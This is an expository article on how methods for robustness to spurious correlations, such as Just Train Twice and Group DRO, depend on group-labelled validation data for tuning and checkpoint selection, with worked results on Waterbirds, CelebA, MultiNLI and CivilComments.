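# Group-labelled validation data in methods for robustness to spurious correlations

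## Spurious correlations, groups and worst-group accuracy

A spurious correlation is a pattern in a dataset that helps predict an example's label but has no part in what the label means. For example, most of the pictures labelled "butterfly" in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, also show flowers. A program that learns from those pictures may rely on the flowers, and the problem can go unnoticed until the program is shown a butterfly without them. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, give this example and also describe neural networks for recognizing pneumonia that relied on hospital-specific metal tokens in chest X-rays. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe networks that appeared to detect cancer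 but relied on the staining patterns of a particular laboratory or scanner.

Researchers have published many methods for training classifiers (programs that assign each input to a class) that stay accurate when such a pattern breaks. Several are presented as not needing a record of which examples break it. Most of these still use one, less conspicuously, to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and they lose much of their benefit without it.

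### Waterbirds and its four groups

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) built the standard test case, Waterbirds. They cut birds out of an existing collection of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The classifier has to label each bird as a waterbird (seabirds and waterfowl) or a landbird (every other species). In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land, so the background alone is a very good predictor of the label.

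The image background is the *spurious attribute*, a feature that correlates with the class label in the training data but does not define the class. A *group* is the set of examples that share a class label and a value of the spurious attribute. Two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are the *minority groups*, where the correlation fails. A *group label* is an annotation of the group an example belongs to.

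The group counts below come from *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023). The last column gives the accuracy that *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports for a network trained in the ordinary way.

| Group | Training images | Validation images | Test images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 | 99.3% |
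| Landbirds on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 133 | 642 | 72.6% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 | 96.3% |

Some papers report these counts incorrectly. Kirichenko and colleagues, and Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, give 3,498 as the number of waterbirds on water, which cannot be right because waterbirds make up only 23% of the training images. LaBonte and colleagues list the counts in the right order but print 2,225 for each of the two landbird test groups. The correct figure is 2,255, as in *ExMap* (2024), which gives the full test set of 5,794 images.

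### Worst-group accuracy

Accuracy is the share of examples that a classifier gets right. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. For a classifier $f$, inputs $x$, class labels $y$ and a set of groups $\mathcal{G}$,

$$\mathrm{WGA}(f) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \Pr\left[f(x) = y \mid g\right].$$

For the network in the table this is 72.6%. Its average accuracy, as Liu and colleagues report it, is 97.3%. Both numbers are correct, and the arithmetic shows how they fit together. The average weights each group by its share of the training set, which is 73.0% for landbirds on land, 22.0% for waterbirds on water, 3.8% for landbirds on water and 1.2% for waterbirds on land:

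$$0.730 \times 99.3 + 0.220 \times 96.3 + 0.038 \times 73.3 + 0.012 \times 72.6 \approx 97.3.$$

Waterbirds on land have a weight of only 1.2%, so the network could have misclassified all of them and still averaged about 96.5%. A rule that used only the background would score 95% on the training images but zero on both minority groups. Sagawa and colleagues chose this weighting because their test set has far more minority images than the training set. Without the weighting, the same network's accuracy on the test images is about 86%, so it matters which average a paper reports.

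Most of the error on waterbirds in forests comes from the correlation between bird and background, rather than from the images being hard to recognize. Kirichenko and colleagues rebuilt the dataset with correlations of different strength and trained the same kind of network on each version. Worst-group accuracy was 91.9% when the background carried no information about the bird, 73.8% at the usual 95% correlation, and 38.4% when the training set had no minority images. About eight points of error remain even without the correlation.

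### Three other benchmarks

Three more datasets recur in this literature. In CelebA, the task is to classify celebrity portraits as blond or not blond. Gender is the spurious attribute because the training set has about sixteen blond women for every blond man.

MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs. The classifier predicts whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The spurious attribute is the presence of a negation word ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing") in the second sentence. Contradictions make up 76% of the training pairs with such a word and 30% of those without one.

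CivilComments consists of online comments, which the classifier sorts into toxic and non-toxic. The spurious attribute is whether a comment mentions a demographic identity. The correlation is weaker here. Of the comments that mention an identity, 16% are labelled toxic, compared with 8% of the rest. The dataset has two versions, and their worst-group figures are not comparable. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks, treats eight identities separately (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White). Crossing them with the two classes gives sixteen groups, which overlap because one comment can mention several identities. Other researchers, including LaBonte and colleagues, merge the eight into a single yes-or-no attribute, which gives four groups.

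| Dataset | Training examples | Largest training group | Smallest training group | The smallest group in validation / test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | Landbirds on land: 3,498 | Waterbirds on land: 56 | 133 / 642 |
| CelebA | 162,770 | Non-blond women: 71,629 | Blond men: 1,387 | 182 / 180 |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | Entailment, no negation: 67,376 | Entailment with negation: 1,521 | 613 / 886 |
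| CivilComments (four groups) | 269,038 | Non-toxic, no identity: 148,186 | Toxic, no identity: 12,731 | 2,111 / 6,455 |

The counts are again from LaBonte and colleagues. The image datasets are old but still in use. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) compares methods on Waterbirds and CelebA.

### Training, validation and test data

Each dataset has three parts. Developers use the *training set* to adjust the network's weights and the *validation set* to compare candidate models and pick one. They use the *test set* only at the end, to estimate how well the finished model works.

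There are many candidates because training has its own settings, called *hyperparameters*. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step, weight decay (or an ℓ2 penalty) keeps the weights small, and the batch size is the number of examples the network processes at a time. Training also runs for many *epochs*, or passes through the training set, and developers can save a copy of the model, called a *checkpoint*, after any of them. *Early stopping* means keeping an early checkpoint instead of the last one. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses *model selection* to mean choosing both the hyperparameters and the checkpoint.

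Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of hyperparameters for each method and trained for 360 epochs on Waterbirds, so a checkpoint after every epoch would give 18,000 candidates per method. The score used to choose among them strongly affects what the final model does. If that score is worst-group accuracy, the group labels of the validation set have shaped the model, even though they were not used to train the network.

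Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, studied a related problem, how to train classifiers that work in settings absent from their training data. They called the choice of hyperparameters "a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model" and considered a method incomplete without a rule for making that choice. The same standard seems fair for methods that are said to need no group labels, because that claim covers the whole procedure, including model selection.

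### ERM and Group DRO

Ordinary training goes by the name of *empirical risk minimization*, or ERM. It looks for the weights $\theta$ that make the average loss over all $n$ training examples as small as possible:

$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

The loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Every example counts equally, so the 56 waterbirds on land make up about 1% of the terms in the Waterbirds sum. A large network can still fit them. Sagawa and colleagues trained one until it classified every training image correctly, but its accuracy on new images from the worst group was only 60.0%. The likely explanation, given by Idrissi and colleagues, is that the network uses the shortcut for the majority and memorizes the exceptions, which does not help it classify new exceptions.

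*Group distributionally robust optimization*, or Group DRO, replaces the average over all examples with the average loss of the worst group. With $L_g(\theta)$ for the average loss over the training examples in group $g$, it looks for

$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{DRO}} = \arg\min_\theta \max_{g \in \mathcal{G}} L_g(\theta).$$

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it draws an example, raises the weight of that example's group by a factor that grows with the loss, rescales all the weights to sum to one, and then adjusts the network in proportion to the group's weight. Groups with high losses therefore have a growing influence on training. The algorithm needs a group label for every training example, but not for the images that the finished model classifies.

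The new objective does not do the job alone. Once a network fits every training example, the worst group's training loss is close to zero as well, and Group DRO has almost nothing left to minimize. Sagawa and colleagues therefore ran both procedures on Waterbirds under three settings, with these test accuracies:

| Setting | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
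|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings, 300 epochs | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong ℓ2 penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping after one epoch | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

The settings that greatly improve Group DRO's worst-group accuracy make ERM's much worse, because under ERM a network that cannot fit all the training data fits the small groups poorly. Among the three Group DRO models, the one with the lowest average accuracy has the highest worst-group accuracy. So even when every training image has a group label, researchers still have to find good settings, and average accuracy is a poor guide to them.

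Group DRO reached 91.4% on Waterbirds after a wider search over settings, guided by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Liu and colleagues use that figure as their reference point, against 72.6% for an ERM baseline. The corresponding figures for Group DRO and ERM are 88.9% and 47.2% on CelebA, 77.7% and 67.9% on MultiNLI, and 69.9% and 57.4% on CivilComments, which has sixteen groups. They treat Group DRO as an upper bound on what might be expected without group labels in training, though more by convention than as a strict limit. Idrissi and colleagues got 89.1% on Waterbirds by discarding training images until all four groups were as small as the smallest, against 87.1% for their own run of Group DRO, a difference within the margin of error.

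The ERM baseline also varies widely between papers. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 60.0% with the default settings of Sagawa and colleagues, 72.6% in Liu and colleagues' comparison, 85.5% in that of Idrissi and colleagues, and 57.3% in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026). Differences in tuning probably explain much of this spread. Liu and colleagues, like Idrissi and colleagues, chose their ERM model by worst-group accuracy on validation data, so their baselines already relied on group labels. A twenty-point improvement over ERM is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the ERM model was tuned.

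### What group labels cost

Group labels take almost no work to get for the benchmarks, but they are seldom so easy to get in real applications. Each background in Waterbirds is known because it was pasted in, the CelebA portraits come with annotated traits, and a search for four words is enough to label all of MultiNLI.

Liu and colleagues concede that even a small group-labelled validation set requires a practitioner who already knows of the spurious correlation and can define groups to match. For example, nobody annotates metal tokens in X-rays before finding out that the network relies on them.

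The group definition may not have to be exact. Sagawa and colleagues ran Group DRO on CelebA without the gender attribute, using "wearing lipstick" in its place along with four irrelevant attributes such as eyeglasses. Worst-group accuracy on the original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for Group DRO with the true attribute and 37.8% for ERM. This is encouraging, but lipstick is a close proxy for gender in this dataset, and choosing a proxy requires some idea of what the spurious attribute is.

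To annotate groups for a toxicity classifier, people have to read each comment and mark every identity it mentions. This is expensive, and LaBonte and colleagues also name privacy and fairness as obstacles. An organization may have no right to record the religion or ethnicity of the people in its data, even to check that its classifier treats them equally.

Costs like these make methods that train without group labels appealing. The best known, *Just Train Twice*, trains a first model and then gives more weight to the examples it got wrong. Garg and colleagues classify methods by whether they use group labels during training, only in validation, or not at all, and they put *Just Train Twice* in the validation-only group. The newer method in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) also normally relies on a group-annotated validation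 set, both to weight its training examples and to select the model. Kumar describes a procedure that uses no group annotations at any stage. It reaches 80.8% on Waterbirds, compared with 85.8% with true group labels.

A method is *fully label-free* if it uses no group labels in training, any later retraining or model selection. The final test may still use them to measure the result. Can a method that trains without group labels also be tuned without them, and how much does that reduce its worst-group accuracy?

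## Finding where a method uses group labels

To tune a method without group labels, a developer first has to know every place where the method uses them. It can use them in six places: the training loss, the held-out examples for any later retraining, the choice of hyperparameters, the choice of checkpoint, the composition of the validation set, and the settings or search ranges that researchers take from earlier papers. A paper's results table usually has a column showing whether the training loss uses group labels. Papers tend to mention the other five uses in appendices, captions and descriptions of the data, if at all.

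### The training loss

Group labels in the training loss are easy to spot because the formula has a group index in it, as the Group DRO objective does. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, add two terms to that objective. Their method, SCER, averages the network's embeddings (the numbers that its last layer receives) over each group. The difference between the averages for waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land gives a "spurious direction". The difference between waterbirds and landbirds on the same background gives a "core direction". Training then minimizes

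$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DRO}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{spur}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{spur}} - \lambda_{\mathrm{core}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{core}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DRO}}$ is the Group DRO loss, and the other two terms grow as the last layer relies more on the spurious and the core direction. Computing either direction takes group labels for the training examples, and Park and colleagues do not pretend otherwise.

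### The reweighting set

Some methods train a network, freeze all but its last layer, and refit that layer on held-out examples called the *reweighting set*. If those examples have group labels, the labels directly affect the final model, even though the initial training didn't use them.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, describe a method of this kind. Its first stage uses class labels only. It computes an average embedding for each class and scores every training example by how much closer it lies to its own class average than to the other one. It then splits the training set at the median score and penalizes differences in loss between the two halves. The low-scoring half should contain most of the examples that break the correlation. The second stage freezes several checkpoints and fits a new last layer $h$ to each, using the group-labelled validation set:

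$$\min_h \; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} L_g^{\mathrm{val}}(h) + \gamma \lVert h \rVert_2^2.$$

Here $L_g^{\mathrm{val}}$ is the average loss on the validation examples of group $g$, so every group has equal weight. The coefficient $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The labelled stage accounts for much of the result. Wang and colleagues compared four versions of the label-free first stage on Waterbirds. Before the second, labelled stage, the four versions' worst-group accuracy ranged from 69.0% to 81.2%. Afterwards, all four were between 90.3% and 91.6%, and the version that started at 69.0% reached 90.6%.

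The quality of the labelled data also matters. With the same network, a last layer fitted to group-balanced training images reached 73.8%, compared with 92.5% for one fitted to validation images. The training set has only 56 waterbirds on land. On CelebA, where the smallest training group has 1,387 images, the gap was less than two points.

A reweighting set can also work without group labels. In *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) have the first model estimate its own uncertainty. They then refit the classifier on a calibration set, weighting each misclassified example by that uncertainty. The formula needs only class labels. An auditor should still check where the calibration examples come from, because a held-out set can be balanced by group even if its examples carry no group labels.

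### Three methods that upweight errors

*Just Train Twice* (JTT), *Learning from Failure* (LfF) and CVaR DRO have no group index in their losses and no reweighting set. All three identify examples that a model does poorly on, assuming that a model relying on the background will do poorly on the minority groups.

JTT first trains an ordinary ERM model $\hat f_{\mathrm{id}}$ for $T$ epochs and collects the training examples it gets wrong:

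$$E = \{(x_i, y_i) : \hat f_{\mathrm{id}}(x_i) \neq y_i\}.$$

It then trains a second model on a dataset that repeats each example in $E$ $\lambda_{\mathrm{up}}$ times, which amounts to minimizing

$$\lambda_{\mathrm{up}} \sum_{(x,y) \in E} \ell(\theta; x, y) + \sum_{(x,y) \notin E} \ell(\theta; x, y).$$

Training of the first model has to stop early, because a network that fits every training example leaves $E$ empty. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues found that $E$ contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, and that these made up 19.1% of $E$. That is about 49 of the 56 images, in a set of roughly 257. With $\lambda_{\mathrm{up}} = 100$, those 257 images account for about 85% of the terms in the second model's loss.

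More than half of the error set is waterbirds on water, a group in which the correlation holds. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because waterbirds are the rarer class. When they removed these images from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%, so part of JTT's benefit seems to come from correcting class imbalance.

LfF trains two networks side by side. The first, $f_B$, is deliberately biased. Its loss is the generalized cross-entropy

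$$\ell_{\mathrm{GCE}} = \frac{1 - f_B(y \mid x)^q}{q},$$

where $f_B(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The gradient of this loss is the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy multiplied by $f_B(y \mid x)^q$. With $q = 0.5$, an example to which the network gives a probability of 0.9 has a factor of 0.95, and one at 0.05 has a factor of 0.22. The network therefore concentrates on what it already finds easy, which early in training tends to be the shortcut. The main network, $f_D$, trains on ordinary cross-entropy with each example weighted by

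$$W(x, y) = \frac{\log f_B(y \mid x)}{\log f_B(y \mid x) + \log f_D(y \mid x)}.$$

If the biased network gives the correct class a probability of 0.05 and the main network gives it 0.4, the weight is 0.77. If those probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6, the weight is 0.17.

CVaR DRO takes its name from the *conditional value at risk*, the average loss over the worst-off fraction $\alpha$ of the examples. It minimizes

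$$\max_{w} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i w_i = 1, \;\; 0 \le w_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n}.$$

Because each weight is capped, the worst choice of $w$ puts equal weight on the $\alpha n$ examples with the highest losses. This objective is appealing because its maximum is an upper bound on the average loss of any group that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the training set, and nobody has to identify the group. The bound holds because equal weights on that group's examples also respect the cap. But it covers waterbirds on land only if $\alpha$ is 1.2% or less, and Liu and colleagues ended up with 20% on Waterbirds.

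The hardest examples also change from step to step. During CVaR DRO training, waterbirds on land made up between 1% and 10% of the highest-loss fraction, and at some points the method upweighted as few as 20% of these waterbirds. JTT builds its error set only once, which seems to help. When Liu and colleagues recomputed the set every 10 epochs, worst-group accuracy was 77.1%, compared with 88.6% when they recomputed it every 50.

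### Hyperparameters and checkpoints

All three methods leave some numbers open: $T$ and $\lambda_{\mathrm{up}}$ for JTT, $q$ for LfF and $\alpha$ for CVaR DRO. Liu and colleagues chose every one of them by worst-group accuracy on the group-labelled validation set. They chose the learning rate, the ℓ2 penalty and the checkpoint in the same way. Validation labels therefore set every entry in this table:

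| Setting | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs of the first model, $T$ | JTT | 60 | 1 |
| Upweighting factor, $\lambda_{\mathrm{up}}$ | JTT | 100 | 50 |
| Bias exponent, $q$ | LfF | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hardest fraction, $\alpha$ | CVaR DRO | 0.2 | 0.00852 |
| Learning rate; ℓ2 penalty | JTT | 0.00001; 1 | 0.00001; 0.1 |
| Learning rate; ℓ2 penalty | LfF | 0.001; 0.0001 | 0.0001; 0.01 |
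| Learning rate; ℓ2 penalty | CVaR DRO | 0.0001; 0.1 | 0.00001; 0.1 |
| Checkpoint | All three | One of up to 300 epochs | One of up to 50 epochs |

The best ℓ2 penalty for JTT on Waterbirds is ten thousand times the one for LfF, and the first JTT model trains for 60 epochs on one dataset and one epoch on the other. The class labels give no reason to choose these values, and all three methods lose much of their benefit when hyperparameters are chosen by average accuracy.

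For CVaR DRO, Liu and colleagues tried $\alpha$ values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 on every dataset. On CelebA they also tried 0.00852, the share of blond men in the training set (1,387 of 162,770). They calculated this share from training group labels, then chose it over the other three values using the validation labels. Their results table has a "No" for CVaR DRO in the column on group labels in the training set. The loss doesn't use those labels, but their CelebA value of $\alpha$ depends on them.

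How much a method depends on labels can also vary with who runs it. Liu and colleagues mention that $q$ was not tuned in the original LfF experiments, so the LfF results in the JTT comparison rely more on labels than the original results did.

An auditor should check separately whether the method uses group labels to choose a checkpoint. A developer who fixes every hyperparameter in advance can still have 300 epochs to choose from, and worst-group accuracy can vary considerably between them. Useful search terms are "early stopping", "best checkpoint" and "model selection".

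### The composition of the validation set

Group information is easiest to miss when it enters through the makeup of the validation set, without any labels. In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of the birds are on the background that matches their class, but in the validation set only half the birds of each class are. A rule that uses only the background therefore scores 50% on the validation set. A developer who picks the model with the highest average accuracy on the 1,199 validation images will reject that rule without ever seeing a group label. Sagawa and colleagues needed to know the background of every image to build the set this way.

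The balance also helps developers who do have labels. At the training proportions, a validation set of this size would contain, instead of 133 waterbirds on land, only about 14, which is too few to measure accuracy on that group precisely.

The composition also affects what "average accuracy" means. Liu and colleagues' ERM network averages 97.3% at the training proportions. The test set has almost the same composition as the validation set, and with the test counts as weights the average is

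$$0.389 \times 99.3 + 0.389 \times 73.3 + 0.111 \times 72.6 + 0.111 \times 96.3 \approx 85.9.$$

Liu and colleagues also tuned their methods "for average accuracy", but they do not state which average they mean, and the gap of eleven points makes that phrase hard to interpret.

Liu and colleagues appear to have used the weighted average, judging by the published figures. Tuned for average accuracy, JTT had a worst-group accuracy of 62.5% on Waterbirds. If accuracy was about equally low in both minority groups, as it is for ERM, the unweighted average could not have exceeded about 81%. The JTT model tuned for worst-group accuracy gets at least 86.7% in every group, so tuning on the unweighted average would have selected it instead. This is only an inference, because the low score might apply only to waterbirds on land, a much smaller part of the set. The code released by Liu and colleagues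 should settle the question.

Both unweighted and weighted averages on this validation set depend on group information. The unweighted average benefits from the balanced backgrounds. The weighted average requires the group label of each validation image, although it uses the labels only to imitate an ordinary validation set.

*Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning* (Asaad, Shadaydeh and Denzler, 2025) compares model selection with and without validation group labels. Its method, GERNE, computes one gradient on a batch with the dataset's full spurious correlation and another on a batch with a weaker one, then extrapolates from the first gradient past the second, in the direction of less bias. Without training group labels, GERNE sorts examples by a first model's confidence instead. Asaad and colleagues selected this version once by worst-group accuracy on the validation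 set and once by worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on the class where the model does worst, which needs only class labels. Switching to worst-class accuracy lowered the result from 90.2% to 89.9% on Waterbirds and from 86.3% to 74.2% on CelebA.

Their explanation is the composition of the two validation sets, and the counts support it. CelebA's validation set has 182 blond men among 19,867 images. If it has about sixteen blond women for every blond man, as the training set does, a model could misclassify all the blond men and lose only about 6% of its accuracy on the blond class. In Waterbirds, a model that misclassifies all the waterbirds on land loses half its accuracy on waterbirds.

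A good result "without validation labels" on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on data collected in the ordinary way. The same is true of ColorMNIST, a dataset of coloured digits in which colour is the spurious attribute. In the version that Park and colleagues use, the correlation in the training set is between 80% and 99%, but the validation set is evenly balanced.

### Settings and search ranges from earlier papers

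A developer who reuses settings from an earlier paper also relies on any group labels used to find them. For both image datasets, Liu and colleagues searched over three pairs of learning rate and ℓ2 penalty, all from Sagawa and colleagues' Group DRO experiments. One of the Waterbirds pairs has a penalty of 1, and both Group DRO and JTT ended up using it. Someone starting from scratch without group labels would have little reason to try such a strong penalty, since it lowers average accuracy.

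The range for $T$ may be another case. Liu and colleagues tried 40, 50 and 60 epochs on Waterbirds. Their results for 20 to 100 epochs show that worst-group accuracy is high from 40 to 60, the same range they searched, and falls on both sides. The only reason they give for the range is that a small training set needs more epochs, which explains a larger $T$ but not these particular limits.

Wide ranges contain less of this information. Park and colleagues, following the protocol of Yang and colleagues, list a range from 1 to about 316 for JTT's upweighting factor and let the first model take from 20% to 80% of the training steps. For JTT on Waterbirds, they report Yang and colleagues' result of 72.0%, far below the original 86.7%. The wider search may explain part of the gap, but the two studies that produced these results also trained their networks differently.

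A default value depends on group labels if somebody chose it by worst-group accuracy on the same benchmark. Using such inherited settings can still be legitimate, but nobody will have done this tuning for a new dataset.

### How papers from 2025 and 2026 report label use

Park and colleagues chose the checkpoint of every method, including ERM, by worst-group accuracy, and they acknowledge that "all methods ultimately rely on group information for final model selection". This rule is consistent, but it means that their tables cannot show how any method would perform without group labels. Their overview of label access is also easy to misread. It lists the attributes as unknown for ERM in both training and validation, which is true of the algorithm but not of how they selected its checkpoint. It lists the attribute as known in training for CVaR DRO, though that method's loss has no group index.

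SCER also has a variant for data without attribute labels, in which another algorithm infers the groups. The paper's table of dataset sizes lists 50,000 training examples, 10,000 test examples and no validation examples for the experiment with this variant, so a reader would want to know which data was used to choose the checkpoint.

Wang and colleagues use a more informative format. One column shows whether training group labels update the network. Another shows whether validation labels are used for selection, for both fitting and selection, or not at all. They place ProME in the category with the most validation access, where its average worst-group accuracy over three datasets is 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the next best method. They also flag the diagnostic experiments in which they gave ProME training group labels it would not normally have.

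Wang and colleagues took the baseline figures from earlier papers with their own protocols, so they call the comparison reported rather than controlled. They also fit each last layer on the full validation set and then ranked the candidates on the same images, which probably makes the ranking scores too optimistic. The test results do not have this problem.

Other papers use "no group labels" for methods that need them to choose a checkpoint. In *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) present D2CP, which uses an image-generating model to split pictures into concepts and turns those a biased classifier relies on most into substitute labels for the spurious attribute. They call D2CP "fully group-unsupervised" and enter "No" for it in a table's group-information column. In the table's caption, they state that they report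 the checkpoint with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. D2CP trains without human group labels but needs them on the validation data to select this checkpoint.

The comparison with GERNE in that table is uneven for the same reason. Zhao and colleagues copied most baselines from the original papers, and for GERNE they took the figures without validation labels, 89.9% on Waterbirds and 74.2% on CelebA. Their own model, D2CP, had those labels. It scores 91.8% on CelebA, 17.6 points above the GERNE figure they used. It is 5.5 points above the GERNE result with validation labels, and the type of network may account for some of that difference.

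Copying also produces very different baselines for the same method. For Group DRO on Waterbirds, Park and colleagues give 78.6%, Zhao and colleagues 86.5%, and Wang and colleagues 91.4%. SCER's 91.2% is far above the first figure but slightly below the last. Park and colleagues also include a separate comparison with an early-stopped version of Group DRO, which they consider its most competitive form.

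Asaad and colleagues report results at three levels of label access and give a model selection rule for each. For the level with group labels in both training and validation, they give the rule as worst-group accuracy on the test set. This may be a slip of wording. If they applied the rule as written, they used test labels to choose the model, and the accuracies at that level are too high to compare with results from a test set that wasn't used for selection.

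The table below applies the audit to the methods in this section. It has no column for the composition of the validation set because the balanced backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set affect every row that uses that dataset.

| Method | Group labels in the training loss | Group-labelled reweighting set | Score for selecting the model | Origin of settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | No | None | Worst-group accuracy | Search ranges from Group DRO experiments |
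| LfF, as Liu and colleagues ran it | No | None | Worst-group accuracy | Search ranges from Group DRO experiments |
| CVaR DRO, as Liu and colleagues ran it | No | None | Worst-group accuracy | As for JTT; $\alpha$ on CelebA from training group counts |
| SCER | Yes | None | Worst-group accuracy | Search ranges from Yang and colleagues |
| ProME | No | Yes | Worst-group accuracy | First-stage settings without a stated origin |
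| D2CP | No | None | Worst-group accuracy, for the checkpoint | Network and tuning method from work that used group labels |
| GERNE, version without any group labels | No | None | Worst-class accuracy | Training setup from Yang and colleagues |

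## Measuring what the validation labels contribute

The direct way to measure what validation group labels contribute is to keep the training method fixed and change only the score that selects the model. Liu and colleagues did this for JTT, LfF and CVaR DRO. They tuned each method by worst-group accuracy on the validation set and then again by average accuracy. Both times they measured worst-group accuracy on the test set:

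| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | Waterbirds, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| LfF | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |

Without the validation labels, JTT loses 24.2 points of worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 40.5 on CelebA. LfF loses the most (33.9 and 52.8 points) and CVaR DRO the least (13.9 and 28.3). All three then do worse on CelebA's worst group than random guessing, which would get about half of the portraits in every group right. Liu and colleagues give no error bars, but random variation between runs is unlikely to explain drops this large.

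The comparison has no row for ERM. The ERM models in the same paper reached 72.6% and 47.2%, higher than any of the average-tuned figures, but Liu and colleagues tuned them for worst-group accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that the three methods depend on validation labels, but not whether the methods still beat ordinary training without those labels. Testing that would require an ERM model tuned for average accuracy.

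### Seven methods under both selection rules

Idrissi and colleagues ran a fuller comparison of ERM, JTT, Group DRO and four simple balancing methods on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. For each method and dataset, they trained 50 random hyperparameter combinations five times each, for a total of 7,000 runs.

The balancing methods use the ordinary loss and change only which examples the network sees:

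- *Class subsampling* discards examples from the larger classes until every class is as small as the smallest. On Waterbirds it keeps all 1,113 waterbirds and 1,113 of the 3,682 landbirds.
- *Group subsampling* does the same with groups. It keeps 56 images from each of the four Waterbirds groups, or 224 out of 4,795.
- *Class reweighting* keeps all the data but draws examples so that each class has an equal share of a batch on average. The share of waterbirds on land rises from 1.2% to 2.5%.
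- *Group reweighting* gives each group an equal share, so waterbirds on land make up 25% of the images the network sees.

The two group-based methods need a group label for every training example, while the two class-based methods need none for training. The next table gives worst-group test accuracy averaged over the four datasets. Idrissi and colleagues report the score and the drop, and the last column is the score minus the drop.

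| Method | Group labels in training | Selected by worst-group accuracy | Drop without validation labels | Selected by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 73.5% | 15.6 | 57.9% |
| JTT | No | 74.1% | 19.7 | 54.4% |
| Class reweighting | No | 76.2% | 13.1 | 63.1% |
| Class subsampling | No | 69.6% | 24.4 | 45.2% |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 78.4% | 17.2 | 61.2% |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 78.8% | 10.4 | 68.4% |
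| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5% | 14.9 | 65.6% |

JTT is 0.6 points better than ERM when both are selected with validation labels, but 3.5 points worse when both are selected without them. A paper that compared JTT selected with labels to ERM selected without them would report a gain of 16.2 points, though ERM would gain 15.6 of those points from the labels alone. JTT's contribution is even smaller if the change of method is counted first, because switching from ERM to JTT without labels loses 3.5 points and adding the labels then gains 19.7. In this study, then, most of the gain in such a comparison comes from the validation labels rather than from JTT.

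The 0.6 points are also unevenly spread. JTT and ERM are within 0.1 points of each other on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. On CelebA, JTT is 4.1 points behind, though its results vary so much between runs (standard deviation 7.7) that the difference means little. JTT is clearly ahead only on CivilComments, with 67.8% against 61.3%. Class reweighting gets 67.5% there with a single round of training, so JTT's advantage may come mostly from balancing toxic and non-toxic comments.

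The same table shows the separate effects of training and validation labels. Group DRO, which uses training labels, improves on ERM by 7.0 points when both have validation labels and by 7.7 when neither does. Validation labels add about twice as much, 15.6 points for ERM and 14.9 for Group DRO, although the validation sets are far smaller. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group information matters most for model selection. A developer who has labelled the training set can set some of it aside for validation, so nobody would deliberately run Group DRO without validation labels, but including that condition helps separate the two effects.

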